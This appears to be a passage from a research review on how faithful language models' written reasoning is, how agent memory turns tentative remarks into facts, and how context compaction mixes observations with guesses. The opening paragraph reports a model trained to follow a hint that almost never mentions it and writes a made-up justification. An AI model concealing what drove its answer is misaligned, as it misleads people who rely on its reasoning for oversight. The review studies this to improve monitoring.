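In another part of the experiment, the researchers rewarded a model during training for choosing the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hint in under 2% of its chains of thought. Often it wrote a justification for the wrong answer instead, so the text contained apparent support that had played no part in the choice.

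As Anthropic acknowledges, these questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought. A model can copy a letter from a hint without reaching any intermediate conclusion. The experiment therefore can't show how faithful a chain of thought is when the model has to work out one result before it can start on the next. Anthropic also trained Claude on difficult math and coding problems to make it rely more on its reasoning. The rate at which Claude disclosed hints rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. These were also multiple-choice questions with hints, so the result has the same limitation.

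Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can describe everything in a large computation. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. They also found that a hint the model never mentions can still influence the conclusion through the written steps. For example, the neighbor's remark might lead the model to look for evidence about the heater, find the coincidence in November and base its diagnosis on that. The written step would then have produced the diagnosis, but the reader still wouldn't know why the model never considered the old refrigerator.

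METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025, suggests thinking of a model's chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as an account of everything the model thought. If that is right, chains of thought should be more informative on harder questions.

Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly a probe of DeepSeek-R1's internal activations and a second model that read its written reasoning improved at predicting its final answer. On exam questions that mainly require recall, the probe was far ahead at first, and the rates of improvement differed by 0.42. On graduate-level science questions, both began near chance and improved together, with a difference of only 0.01. In GPT-OSS 120B, the difference fell only from 0.44 on the recall questions to 0.23 on the science questions, so even on hard questions the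 text lagged somewhat behind the model's internal commitment to an answer.

### Cutting and editing a chain

A more direct way to test whether a written step matters is to remove or alter it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one, they cut a chain of reasoning after each sentence and made a 175-billion-parameter model answer immediately. If its answer matched the one it gave after the full chain, the remaining sentences had not changed the answer.

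In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the written reasoning and let the model continue. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. They changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning. The model multiplied correctly and got 6%, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67%. Its answer depended on the written step, so it inherited the error.

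This dependence varied greatly between tasks. On algebra problems, the chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks, probably because the larger model could answer more questions without written steps. Dependence also didn't guarantee better answers. On a set of logic questions, the chain had the second-largest influence on the answer but improved accuracy by only one point.

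These models wrote chains of about four sentences. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran similar tests on nine open-weight reasoning models, using mathematics, science and logic problems that all of them could solve. They edited each chain at one of five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and had the model continue eight times. It passed if at least five continuations reached the right answer. There were seven edits:

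- a correct step written by another model
- a paraphrase of the whole chain so far
- random characters scattered through the latest step
- a paragraph from Wikipedia in place of that step
- an incorrect step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic

Most models solved nearly every problem, whatever the edit. The two strongest still solved more than 99% of problems after five incorrect steps, with some reasoning of their own after each step. Recovery depended mainly on the model that continued the chain. QwQ-32B solved 97% of problems when it continued edited chains from the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, while the smallest model solved only 67% when it continued QwQ's chains.

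This result is much better than those of the earlier experiments with wrong drafts and misleading lines of thought, partly because of the experiment's design. The models had already solved every problem, and every edit except the paraphrase left their earlier work intact. A model can check a false statement against its own correct equations if they still appear above it.

The same point may explain why early edits did more harm. Hardly any correct work remains after an edit at 10%, compared with nearly all of it after an edit at 90%. An early error also leaves more steps that can build on it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted errors into chains by Gemma-2-9B. The model then gave a wrong answer 34% of the time if the error came a quarter of the way through and 23% if it came three quarters of the way through. The rate was 20% when one or two steps remained and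 41% when at least nine did, though some of that increase comes from the difficulty of the tasks rather than the number of steps left.

Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt. Von Recum and colleagues had a language model look for doubt in the 20 sentences after each edit. In unedited chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in chains that later reached the right answer. But models also wrote "wait" after a correct step from another model, then checked the step and accepted it. So "wait" often marks unfamiliar text rather than a detected error. This fits Theron's finding that planted low ratings triggered rechecking of both sound and faulty steps.

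The paraphrase had the opposite effect. It kept the content but removed many hedges, and only 7% to 8% of the sentences before and after the edit expressed doubt. The models continued in this more assertive style, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. In four of five models, an early paraphrase also shortened the chain by about 60%. Hedges may therefore matter because they lead the model to check its work, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of losing doubt from the effect of the general change in style.

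Adding doubt was less effective than this suggests. The researchers put "Wait" directly after each edit on the logic problems. When the edit came at the earliest point, this raised the pass rate by 20.5 points after the unrelated opening, but by only 0.9 points after an incorrect step, where there was often little room for improvement. Recovering from an incorrect step also made chains 9% to 32% longer in eight of the models and almost five times as long in Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

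All of these edits change what a step says, so they do not show whether models track support. The proposed test with the household's heater would instead keep a claim the same and weaken only the evidence for it.

### Repaired or never used

When an edit does not change the answer, the model may have corrected the error, or it may never have used the edited step. Suppose someone changes the household's monthly saving from $30 to $45, which would pay for the $90 timer in two months, but the model still writes three. It was using and checking its written reasoning if it recalculated the saving. But if it had already arrived at three months before writing the saving down, its answer never depended on the written figure.

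The obvious evidence is what a model writes after an error in its reasoning. Jia and Mu sorted more than 21,000 of Gemma's continuations into "silent bypass", where the model continues as if the error were not there, "self-correction", where it points the error out, and "error propagation", where it follows the error to a wrong answer. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, 94.5% of continuations were silent bypasses and 1.6% were self-corrections. Taken literally, this means the model hardly needed its written steps.

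But bypasses are hard to tell apart from self-corrections. A language model did most of the sorting, and when Jia and Mu reworded its instructions, the share of bypasses among continuations with right answers ranged from 4% to 89%. Two people who sorted 500 continuations agreed on 97% of them, and they found more bypasses and fewer self-corrections than the language model had with its original instructions. Readers can judge only the written text, though, and a model may correct an error without mentioning it. Arcuschin and colleagues describe a solution in which GPT-4o defined a quantity y by the mistaken equation y = 2 × y, then silently used the correct value of 140 two steps later. They suspect that most such repairs happen because the model has memorized the problem.

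The share of errors that lead to a wrong answer is more reliable because it does not depend on that distinction. The table gives this share for three models. MMLU is a set of exam questions in many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Tasks | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
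| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

In Gemma and Llama, the written steps mattered more on tasks that the model found harder. The type of error does not explain this, because when the researchers changed only numbers, Gemma's share was 3.9% on GSM8K but 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high, because some right answers were scored as wrong. In a random sample, human readers put Gemma's share there at 24%, still higher than their figures for the other two sets. The reasoning model's low shares fit the results of von Recum and colleagues but do not show whether the model repaired the errors or ignored them.

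Changing a model's activations gives better evidence than editing its text, because it adds no visible error that the model could respond to. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses this method on chains of invented facts. Suppose a prompt says that Bim's mentor is Tolk, that Tolk's rival is Vane and that Sorn's rival is Dreb, and asks for the rival of Bim's mentor. The model writes "Tolk", then "Vane". In a second run, the researchers change the first fact so that Bim's mentor is Sorn. They record the activations at the word "Sorn" and insert them at the word "Tolk" in the first run. If the model now answers "Dreb", the content of that step must have affected the answer, because general disruption would not favor that particular name.

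In Qwen3-4B, swapping the activations of reasoning steps produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with about 11% when the researchers inserted the same activations at a random position. Editing the text of the same steps produced it 88.2% of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model uses its steps. But part of the gap may come from the swapping method, since even swapping the activations of the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time.

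Their smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied less on its written steps as the problems got longer. The success rate of the swaps fell from 68% with two facts to 30% with six. In Jia and Mu's study, by contrast, harder tasks increased reliance on the text. It may matter that every fact in the lookup problems stays in the prompt, where the model can read it again, while an arithmetic result may exist only in the chain. Neither study tested models above 9 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

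Inserted errors may also be unlike the ones that models make themselves. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, turned 1,260 unedited chains into graphs that record how each step relates to earlier ones. Reasoning models did not use most of their wrong steps to derive the final answer. On average, they checked a recent step 19 times per chain and a finished answer 6 times. When they explicitly corrected a step, the new version was more often right and more often led to the correct answer. Many natural errors therefore don't fit either reading exactly, because the model wrote the step as part of its reasoning and then openly abandoned it.

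A step in the written argument may have had no effect on the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that only a small share of the steps in mathematical chains influence the final answer, and that these are mixed in with "decorative" ones. Lee and colleagues also found that their graphs did not match measurements of which steps causally affected which others. A check that follows premise links, the records of which earlier claims a step depends on, can show that the written argument is sound, but the model may have reached its answer by another route.

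## A study of tentative remarks that agent memory stores as facts

In most of these experiments, the model could still read its earlier reasoning. An agent that works with someone for weeks can't keep every conversation in its context window, so it relies on a memory that a separate program writes. That program may shorten "the heater is probably responsible" to "the heater caused the rise". The next session starts from a claim that looks settled, with no sign that it was inferred from two events in the same month.

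### From a remark to a decision

Products such as mem0 and LangMem build this kind of memory. A language model reads the conversation and extracts "facts", which are short statements that make sense on their own. The product stores them, and when a later request comes in, it finds the statements closest in meaning to the request and adds them to the agent's prompt. The agent usually gets these statements without the conversation they came from.

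Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, traced such statements to the decisions they led to. An agent controlled access to a company's resources and could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if the person's entitlement was unclear. The clearance levels, from lowest to highest, were viewer, editor, admin, and owner. Early in each test conversation, someone mentioned that a colleague, Alice, had become an admin, which was true at the time. Unrelated messages followed, and Alice later went back to being a viewer.

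When the conversation included Alice's demotion, both products, mem0 and LangMem, recorded it, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the demotion happened in a session the agent never saw, mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". LangMem dated the promotion to "last week", a phrase whose meaning depends on when it is read. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. According to Kwon, these were all the requests that exceeded Alice's real clearance.

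Kwon writes that nothing marked the record as out of date, although mem0's version included a date that could have prompted a check. A more tentative record would not have revealed the demotion, but it might have led the agent to escalate.

This test is weak evidence that the products remove hedges. Kwon describes the remarks as casual and hedged, but the examples the paper prints for the two products are offhand statements without words like "probably". Better evidence comes from a test of Zep, a product that reconciles new statements with old ones. Kwon gave it remarks about 12 people. Zep never stored "probably an admin" as a flat fact, but it stored "rumor has it" remarks that way for 11 of the 12.

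In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) found the same loss in mem0. Given the remark "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg", mem0 recorded a promotion as fact and dated it "around late July or early August 2026", though nobody had mentioned a date. Of ten remarks based on hearsay, mem0 stored nothing for two. A program that looks for missing hedges and sources flagged five of the other eight, though about a quarter of its flags on real memories are false alarms.

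How often agent memory stores tentative remarks as facts seems to depend on the material. Kwon examined 20 faulty memories from conversations written to contain hearsay, and 11 of them had lost a hedge, a source or some other qualification. Only 2 of 29 faulty memories from real business emails had lost one. The other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. For example, one email asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics team could build a report, and the memory said that Lynn worked with Steve in logistics. So in ordinary email, the memory model may more often store its own poorly supported conclusions as fact than drop a qualification. However, Kwon was the only person who labeled the emails, and gave the same label only 70% of the time on a second pass.

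### How wording changes the decision

Kwon tested what the agent responds to by removing the store and putting the false claim that Alice was an admin directly into the prompt. Five models each handled 72 requests for each wording of the claim. The table gives the share of requests that the models wrongly granted. The "reportedly" row comes from a follow-up test with the same design.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
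|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "A user states" | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Reportedly" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| "Probably" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The figure 0.81 is the share of requests that an admin could make but a viewer could not. The same figure appears for every model, so each treated the plain statement as completely true.

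The same table shows that models can use a hedge when they see it. With the request and rules unchanged, the word "probably" stopped every wrong grant by Sonnet and Haiku. In Johnson, Merchant and Keil's second experiment, by contrast, people stated their doubt and then ignored it. When an agent acts on a tentative remark stored as fact, at least part of the problem is that the agent never saw the doubt.

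But the models did not recognize every hedge. Four of the five treated a claim marked "reportedly" like a plain statement. Their written reasoning suggests different causes. In 18 of the 19 cases where Sonnet granted a request based on such a claim, it pointed out that the claim was unverified or came from memory. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the problem. GPT-5.4, a stronger model that Kwon tested separately, wrongly granted only 5% of requests when the claim was worded as hearsay.

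The results also don't show whether the models respond in proportion to the degree of doubt, since a model that refused to grant anything at any sign of doubt would produce the same zeros. Hedges had less effect in a similar test with project budgets. When the memory said that the remaining budget was "probably around" an inflated figure, Sonnet wrongly approved 33% of expenses, compared with 38% when the memory stated the figure plainly.

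Kwon concludes that the agents respond to the confidence of the wording and not to the source. Naming an official record as the source also produced a rate of 0.81, but this is weak evidence because the plain statement had already produced the highest rate possible for an admin, so a better source couldn't raise it. The comparison with "a user states" is more informative, because an unnamed user is a poor authority on clearances. This wording clearly reduced wrong grants only in Haiku.

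A general tendency to approve requests doesn't explain the results. When Alice was an admin but the memory listed her as a viewer without hedging, all three models that Kwon tested denied her legitimate requests. GPT-4o-mini denied them even when the memory entry included "probably" or "rumor has it".

Kwon wrote all the scenarios and mostly ran the models at temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most probable next token. The rates therefore describe a small set of constructed cases, not how often such mistakes happen in real use. When Kwon reran three models with random sampling, "probably" still led to at most half as many wrong grants as the plain statement.

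### Labels, instructions and a second source

Kwon tested an obvious remedy, which is to leave the memory as it is and label it "unverified". The test used the access-control task with both wrong and correct memories. When the memory is correct, a useful agent should make a decision and not escalate.

| Model | Wrong grants, no label | Wrong grants, "unverified" label | Needless escalations when the labeled memory was right |
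|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

The label had little or no effect on wrong grants in three models. In the other two, it prevented many wrong grants but also made the agents escalate many requests they could have decided.

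When told to distrust the memory and escalate any decision that depended on it, all five models made no wrong grants, but they escalated every request, even when the memory was right. This was almost inevitable, because they had no other information about Alice's clearance.

It is unclear why the label did so much worse than "recorded but never verified" in the wording test. Kwon suggests that an agent can easily ignore a label next to a confident statement, so the doubt should be part of the claim itself. But "Alice is an admin, though this is unverified" also adds a warning to a confident statement, and it worked fairly well. The exact words may matter as much as their position, and Kwon didn't vary the two separately.

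Kwon got better results by telling the model that extracts the facts to preserve hedges and sources. When the memories came from hearsay, the agent wrongly granted 10% of requests, down from 45%, and escalated 70%, up from 35%. The model still recorded firm statements as firm, and the agent acted on them without escalating. This remedy adds caution only where the speaker expressed doubt, but it still requires the model that later reads the memory to understand the hedge.

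The hedge must also remain when the memory is later shortened. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) recorded the same doubt either as an aside in brackets or as separate fields labeled "source" and "certainty". Two Claude models then compressed eight notes into 25 or 12 words. The table gives the share of compressed memories from which another model could still recover the doubt.

| Compressing model and claims | Labeled fields | Bracketed aside |
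|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, first 60 claims | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5, first 60 claims | 56.1% | 40.8% |
| Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% |

Kwon registered a prediction before running the test on the new claims. Lengthening the bracketed note did not help. Labeled fields did worse on some claims whose sources disagreed, because a single field had to hold both sources. Even with labels, Haiku left out the doubt in most cases, often because it dropped the whole claim.

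Several memory designs make such records a permanent part of the store. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) stores each claim with its origin, evidence and degree of belief, and *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) records each claim's source and whether the agent may treat it as fact. Both report results on benchmarks for remembering long conversations, which is a different ability from making suitably cautious decisions.

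The most effective remedy was a second source, a directory of current clearances that Kwon gave the agent in addition to its memory. Three models then decided all 30 of their requests correctly, without escalating any. The directory was always right by design, so the test doesn't show what happens when the directory is also out of date. A second source would help much less if its entry came from the same remark as the memory.

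### Many states of doubt, one output

In Kwon's examples, the memory model removed doubt that was present in the conversation. Doubt can also disappear before a model writes anything down. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that this happens in most handoffs between the parts of an agent system.

Suppose an agent choosing a search query gives three possible queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case, and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. If it always sends the most likely query, the search engine receives the same words both times. The agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, but any check based only on the query must give both cases the same score.

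Shi and colleagues call the effect on later steps "confidence laundering". A complete query, a fluent answer or a correctly filled form looks ready to use, and a later step may wrongly treat this as evidence that the decision behind it was sound.

Like UProp's estimate, this uncertainty concerns what the model will write, not how strong the evidence is. A memory model might assign a high probability to one wording of the statement about Alice even though the statement rests on one old remark. Passing on the model's internal uncertainty would not reveal that weakness.

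### Numbers, sentences or internal states

Shi and colleagues want each handoff to include a "carrier" that preserves the sender's doubt. The simplest carrier is a confidence score, but they argue that a score does not show what is in doubt or what the receiver should do about it. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a shopping agent that may have low confidence because many shirts fit the request or because the customer never gave a size. The agent should choose carefully among the shirts in the first case and ask for the size in the second. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a score can also become separated from the claim it describes.

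A written explanation can convey more than a number, but Shi and colleagues object that it depends on phrasing and leaves out information. They prefer to send "latent uncertainty", information about doubt taken from the sender's hidden activations.

They tested this with Qwen-1.5B, a small model that answered questions by searching the web. For each question, they sampled 20 answers, grouped them by meaning, and labeled the model uncertain if the answers were spread over many meanings. They then tried to predict this label from what a receiver might get. The AUROC was 0.618 with the answer alone, 0.667 with an added score, 0.785 with a written description of the uncertainty and 0.874 with hidden activations.

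The activations contained information missing from the answer, but the experiment can't show that a single number carries too little information. The label comes from a measure of how spread out the answers were, so a receiver given that measure could have predicted the label almost perfectly. The classifier that read the activations also produced one number per question, and passing on that number would have preserved its AUROC of 0.874. The experiment therefore shows that the particular score it used was poor. It also didn't test whether a receiver would make better decisions.

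Shi and colleagues did test this in the later LProp study. A sender read private evidence and passed its candidate answers to a receiver, which then saw further evidence and could revise the answer. The table shows how many questions Qwen3-8B got right with each carrier.

| Questions | Before revision | Probabilities only | Summary of 128 tokens | Activations and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
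| BoolQ (1,000) | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
| StrategyQA (480) | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
| MMLU mathematics (314) | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
| HotpotQA (512) | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

Activations gave the best result on all four sets, but on BoolQ a short summary provided 116 of the 131 additional right answers. The summary described the sender's evidence, not the sender's uncertainty, which suggests that a receiver can correct many inherited errors if it is given the evidence for an answer. Activations may also have had an advantage, because Shi and colleagues do not list the summary version among the versions they retrained, each for its own kind of input.

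Written records of confidence can also improve calibration. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) had agents store in memory a confidence figure and a written explanation for every action. The average gap between an agent's final confidence and its success rate fell from 30.6 points to 10.9 on simulated household tasks, and from 33.5 to 18.5 on an online shopping task. But the method depends on how well the model can state its confidence. When Shi and colleagues tested a version that also makes the agent reconsider doubtful actions, its AUROC on BoolQ was 0.70 with Qwen3-8B but 0.42, worse than guessing, with Mistral-7B.

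Internal carriers can use fewer tokens, but they are harder to deploy. LProp processed about 580 tokens per BoolQ question with Qwen3-8B, compared with about 4,700 for the method that relies on written confidence and reflection. However, LProp needs access to the model's activations, which most commercial interfaces do not provide, as Matsnev points out. Its trained parts also have to be fitted to each model, so a company can't simply pass activations from one provider's model to another's. Matsnev's own method needs only a prompt, which has the agent rate its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request separately. This made agents better at recognizing when to ask for clarification, so separate ratings can solve part of the problem that Shi and colleagues raise about using a single number.

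People can't read activations either. An employee reviewing Alice's access could understand a note such as "someone mentioned this in June; not checked since", but not a list of 64 numbers. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend adding a readable summary wherever people need to inspect the handoff.

Another objection is that the receiver could estimate the risk itself. The argument with the two search queries rules this out only if the receiver sees nothing but the query. If it also has the original question, it can write several queries of its own and see how much they differ, though this takes more work. Shi and colleagues agree that such checks are useful and often necessary, but say that they cannot fully recover the sender's state. Some decisions don't require that state. With the directory, Kwon's agents decided every request correctly without knowing how doubtful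 the memory was. But if nobody has measured the heater's consumption, a later session can judge the diagnosis only from what was stored in memory.

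## A study of agent summaries that mix observations with guesses

An agent can also lose the evidence for a claim within a single task. When its history outgrows what the model can read, most agent systems use context compaction. A model, often the same one, writes a summary, and the software removes the history that the summary covers. The agent continues from its original instructions, the summary and its latest step. The summary is its only record of the removed history, and the model also uses it to write the next summary. As *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, an agent can't detect errors from the compacted context alone.

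In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 prompts that agent systems use to request summaries. Twenty-one of the prompts ask for decisions or next steps. The resulting summaries therefore mix what the agent observed with new reasoning about what to do, and their format doesn't distinguish the two.

### Which entries had a source

Min and Chen ran an agent three times on each of 90 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps and users. GPT-5.6 Luna acted as the agent and wrote the summaries, using a prompt from the open-source agent system OpenClaw. The researchers set a low limit on the history so that compaction happened during the tasks.

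The study counted an entry as sourced if it came from the previous summary or from an environment output (anything the apps returned). It calls all other entries "unsupported", though a claim can have a source and still be weakly supported. The entries were sorted using Jev, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability.

| Section of the summary | Entries | Without a source |
|---|---|---|
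| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

These shares are upper limits, because Jev often misses a source. In a check on 300 decisions and open tasks, it recognized only 64.2% of the sourced entries. The published percentages imply that about 18% of that sample had no source, but Jev flagged about 45% as unsourced, so most of its flags were wrong.

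The figure for pending requests partly reflects the definition. The user's instructions don't count as a source, because the agent can still read them after compaction, and OpenClaw puts the user's request at the top of the pending requests section in every summary. With 667 summaries, that would account for about half of the 1,384 entries.

Cleaning up one summary does not keep unsourced entries out of later ones, because the model has to list decisions and open tasks again each time and works them out afresh. Only 20.5% of the unsourced entries in these two sections reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. Yet the average number per summary hardly fell, from 4.3 in the first to 3.9 in the second and 3.8 after that. Some entries counted as new may be old ones reworded, since the researchers matched entries by their text.

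The share of decisions and open tasks without a source fell from 54.9% in first summaries to 29.6% from the third onwards. This doesn't show that later summaries were better grounded, because if one summary includes a guess about the household's heater, that summary counts as a source when the next one repeats the guess.

### From a summary entry to a failed task

Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. Min and Chen set aside nine because the benchmark's solution compared song lengths in seconds with workout lengths in minutes. For the other 35, language models traced the failure back to the action that caused it and checked whether that action came from the summary. In 29 of these runs, the agent had carried out a specific summary entry. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in any environment output, 3 contradicted an output, and 4 had support.

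In one task, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with movie titles "as per their request". The agent found a note listing movies, but Leslie had asked for only some of them. The summary then listed "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message" as an open task, leaving out the condition that the titles had to match Leslie's request. After compaction, the agent followed the summary and sent every title in the note, even though the user's original wording was still in its prompt. Fifteen of the failures involved an entry that changed the meaning of the task in this way.

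The tracing shows how these runs failed, but not that unsourced entries are especially risky. Nine of the 35 failures came from variants of a single task, and the researchers did not trace successful runs, in which agents presumably followed summary entries too. In the 300-entry sample, unsourced entries were correct almost as often as sourced ones, at 90.6% and 92.2%. By those percentages, only about 5 of the 24 incorrect entries had no source, a much smaller share than among the traced failures. One reason may be that the researchers counted only environment outputs as support when tracing failures, but also counted the previous summary when checking the sample.

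### Judging and deleting entries

The remedy that Min and Chen propose, Source-Judged Compaction, has three stages:

1. The usual model generates a summary in its usual format.
2. A program splits the summary into entries and searches the environment outputs for passages related to each one. Jev then estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary, and not only plans, decisions or readings of the task.
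3. The program deletes every entry with a probability below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. The agent continues from this shorter summary, which also becomes the basis for the next one.

The researchers measured reliability as the share of tasks an agent solved in all three runs. OfficeBench consists of office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Tasks and agent model | Full history | Ordinary summaries | Pruned by Jev | Pruned by the agent's own model |
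|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% | 60.0% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 70.5% |

Pruning with Jev raised reliability by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points over ordinary summaries. The smallest gain is two tasks out of 95. Average success rose by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three of the four settings and fell by 1.0 point in the other.

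When the agent's own model judged the entries, reliability fell below that of ordinary summaries in three settings. The agent's model and Jev deleted similar shares of entries, but the agent's model was less consistent. Given the same requests five times, it changed its answer on 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for Jev. The exact threshold mattered less than the choice of judge, since moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 changed the share of deleted entries by at most about 10 percentage points.

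The method adds one request to Jev per compaction, which costs about $1.20 to $1.50 per 1,000 tasks. The other models used 1.3% to 8.0% fewer tokens in total because the summaries were shorter.

Open tasks and pending requests made up 15% of all entries but 60% of the deleted ones. Min and Chen did not try deleting both sections outright or leaving them out of the prompt, so some of the gain may come from having fewer plans in the summary, whether or not those plans had a source.

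### Why a source is a poor stand-in for support

One example suggests how pruning a summary helps. A user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as a yes or a no, but the summary described the request as a decision to omit meditation. The agent deleted the meditation line from the log and failed in two of three runs. With the summary entry removed, it went back to the user's words, changed the answer to "no" and succeeded every time. Pruning worked because the agent could still read the original request. Min and Chen did not test longer conversations, where compaction may also remove the user's earlier messages.

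A claim can have a source and still be poorly supported. Suppose an agent has read the household's bills and the receipt for the heater, and the summary contains the entry "The heater bought in November caused the $60 rise". The month and the amount both come from documents, so the entry, including its causal claim, would probably pass a test that checks only whether it contains sourced information. In the 300-entry sample, Jev's source score ranked correct entries above incorrect ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.444.

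A sound inference may also have no source that states it directly. If the agent had compared three years of bills and concluded that the supplier's prices had not changed, no single bill would contain that conclusion. Pruning might delete the conclusion, and the agent might no longer have the bills in its context to work it out again. In one AppWorld task, pruning removed a useful note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered this restriction from the instructions, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of three runs.

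Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied how much an agent can lose when a sound conclusion disappears. A coding agent running on Qwen3.8-27B was asked to make text copied from a terminal program come out clean. It worked out in its reasoning that an extension could intercept the program's own copy function, but its context was compacted before it had written any of the extension's code. The researchers restarted the session from that moment many times and counted how often the agent still built the extension.

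It did so in all 15 runs without compaction but in only 13 of 35 with an ordinary summary. The summary writer could not see the agent's reasoning, and in 26 of the 35 summaries it stated flatly that the plan was impossible. Some agents then treated this conclusion as their own finding, and one wrote "Confirmed". But in these runs, the outcome had no clear link to whether the summary contained that conclusion.

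The agents' expectations when they reread the program's code mattered more. Across all the compaction methods tested with Qwen, agents that had already mentioned the plan carried it out in 65 of 76 runs, compared with 38 of 86 for agents that read the same code without having mentioned it. The comparison is exploratory and comes from one coding session, but it suggests that evidence alone may not lead an agent back to a conclusion it has already reached.

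### Evidence that never reached the agent

Pruning can only select from what is already in the history. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured losses before that point in an agent that diagnosed computer faults from system records. The software around the model cut off tool results at a fixed length. This shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results, although even the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the model's context window. Because the cut always removed the end of a result, one field reached the model in 4.7% of the affected calls and another in 99.3%.

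The agent also divided its work among 554 smaller workers. 98 of them passed on nothing, so the next stage received the same input whether a worker had found nothing or had failed to report its findings. Deleting an entry from a summary creates the same ambiguity.

In a controlled test, the cuts did not reduce accuracy when the agent had another way to find the fault. It was right in 15 of 15 runs with the cuts and 14 of 15 without them, but the median number of tool calls rose from 53 without the cuts to 68 with them. On one larger record where the fault was harder to spot, the agent succeeded in none of 5 runs with the cuts and 3 of 6 without them. That is too few runs to settle how much the losses affect accuracy.

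### Deleting a claim or labeling it

A system could keep an unsourced claim and label it as a guess. Min and Chen did not test this, but other experiments show when each approach might work.

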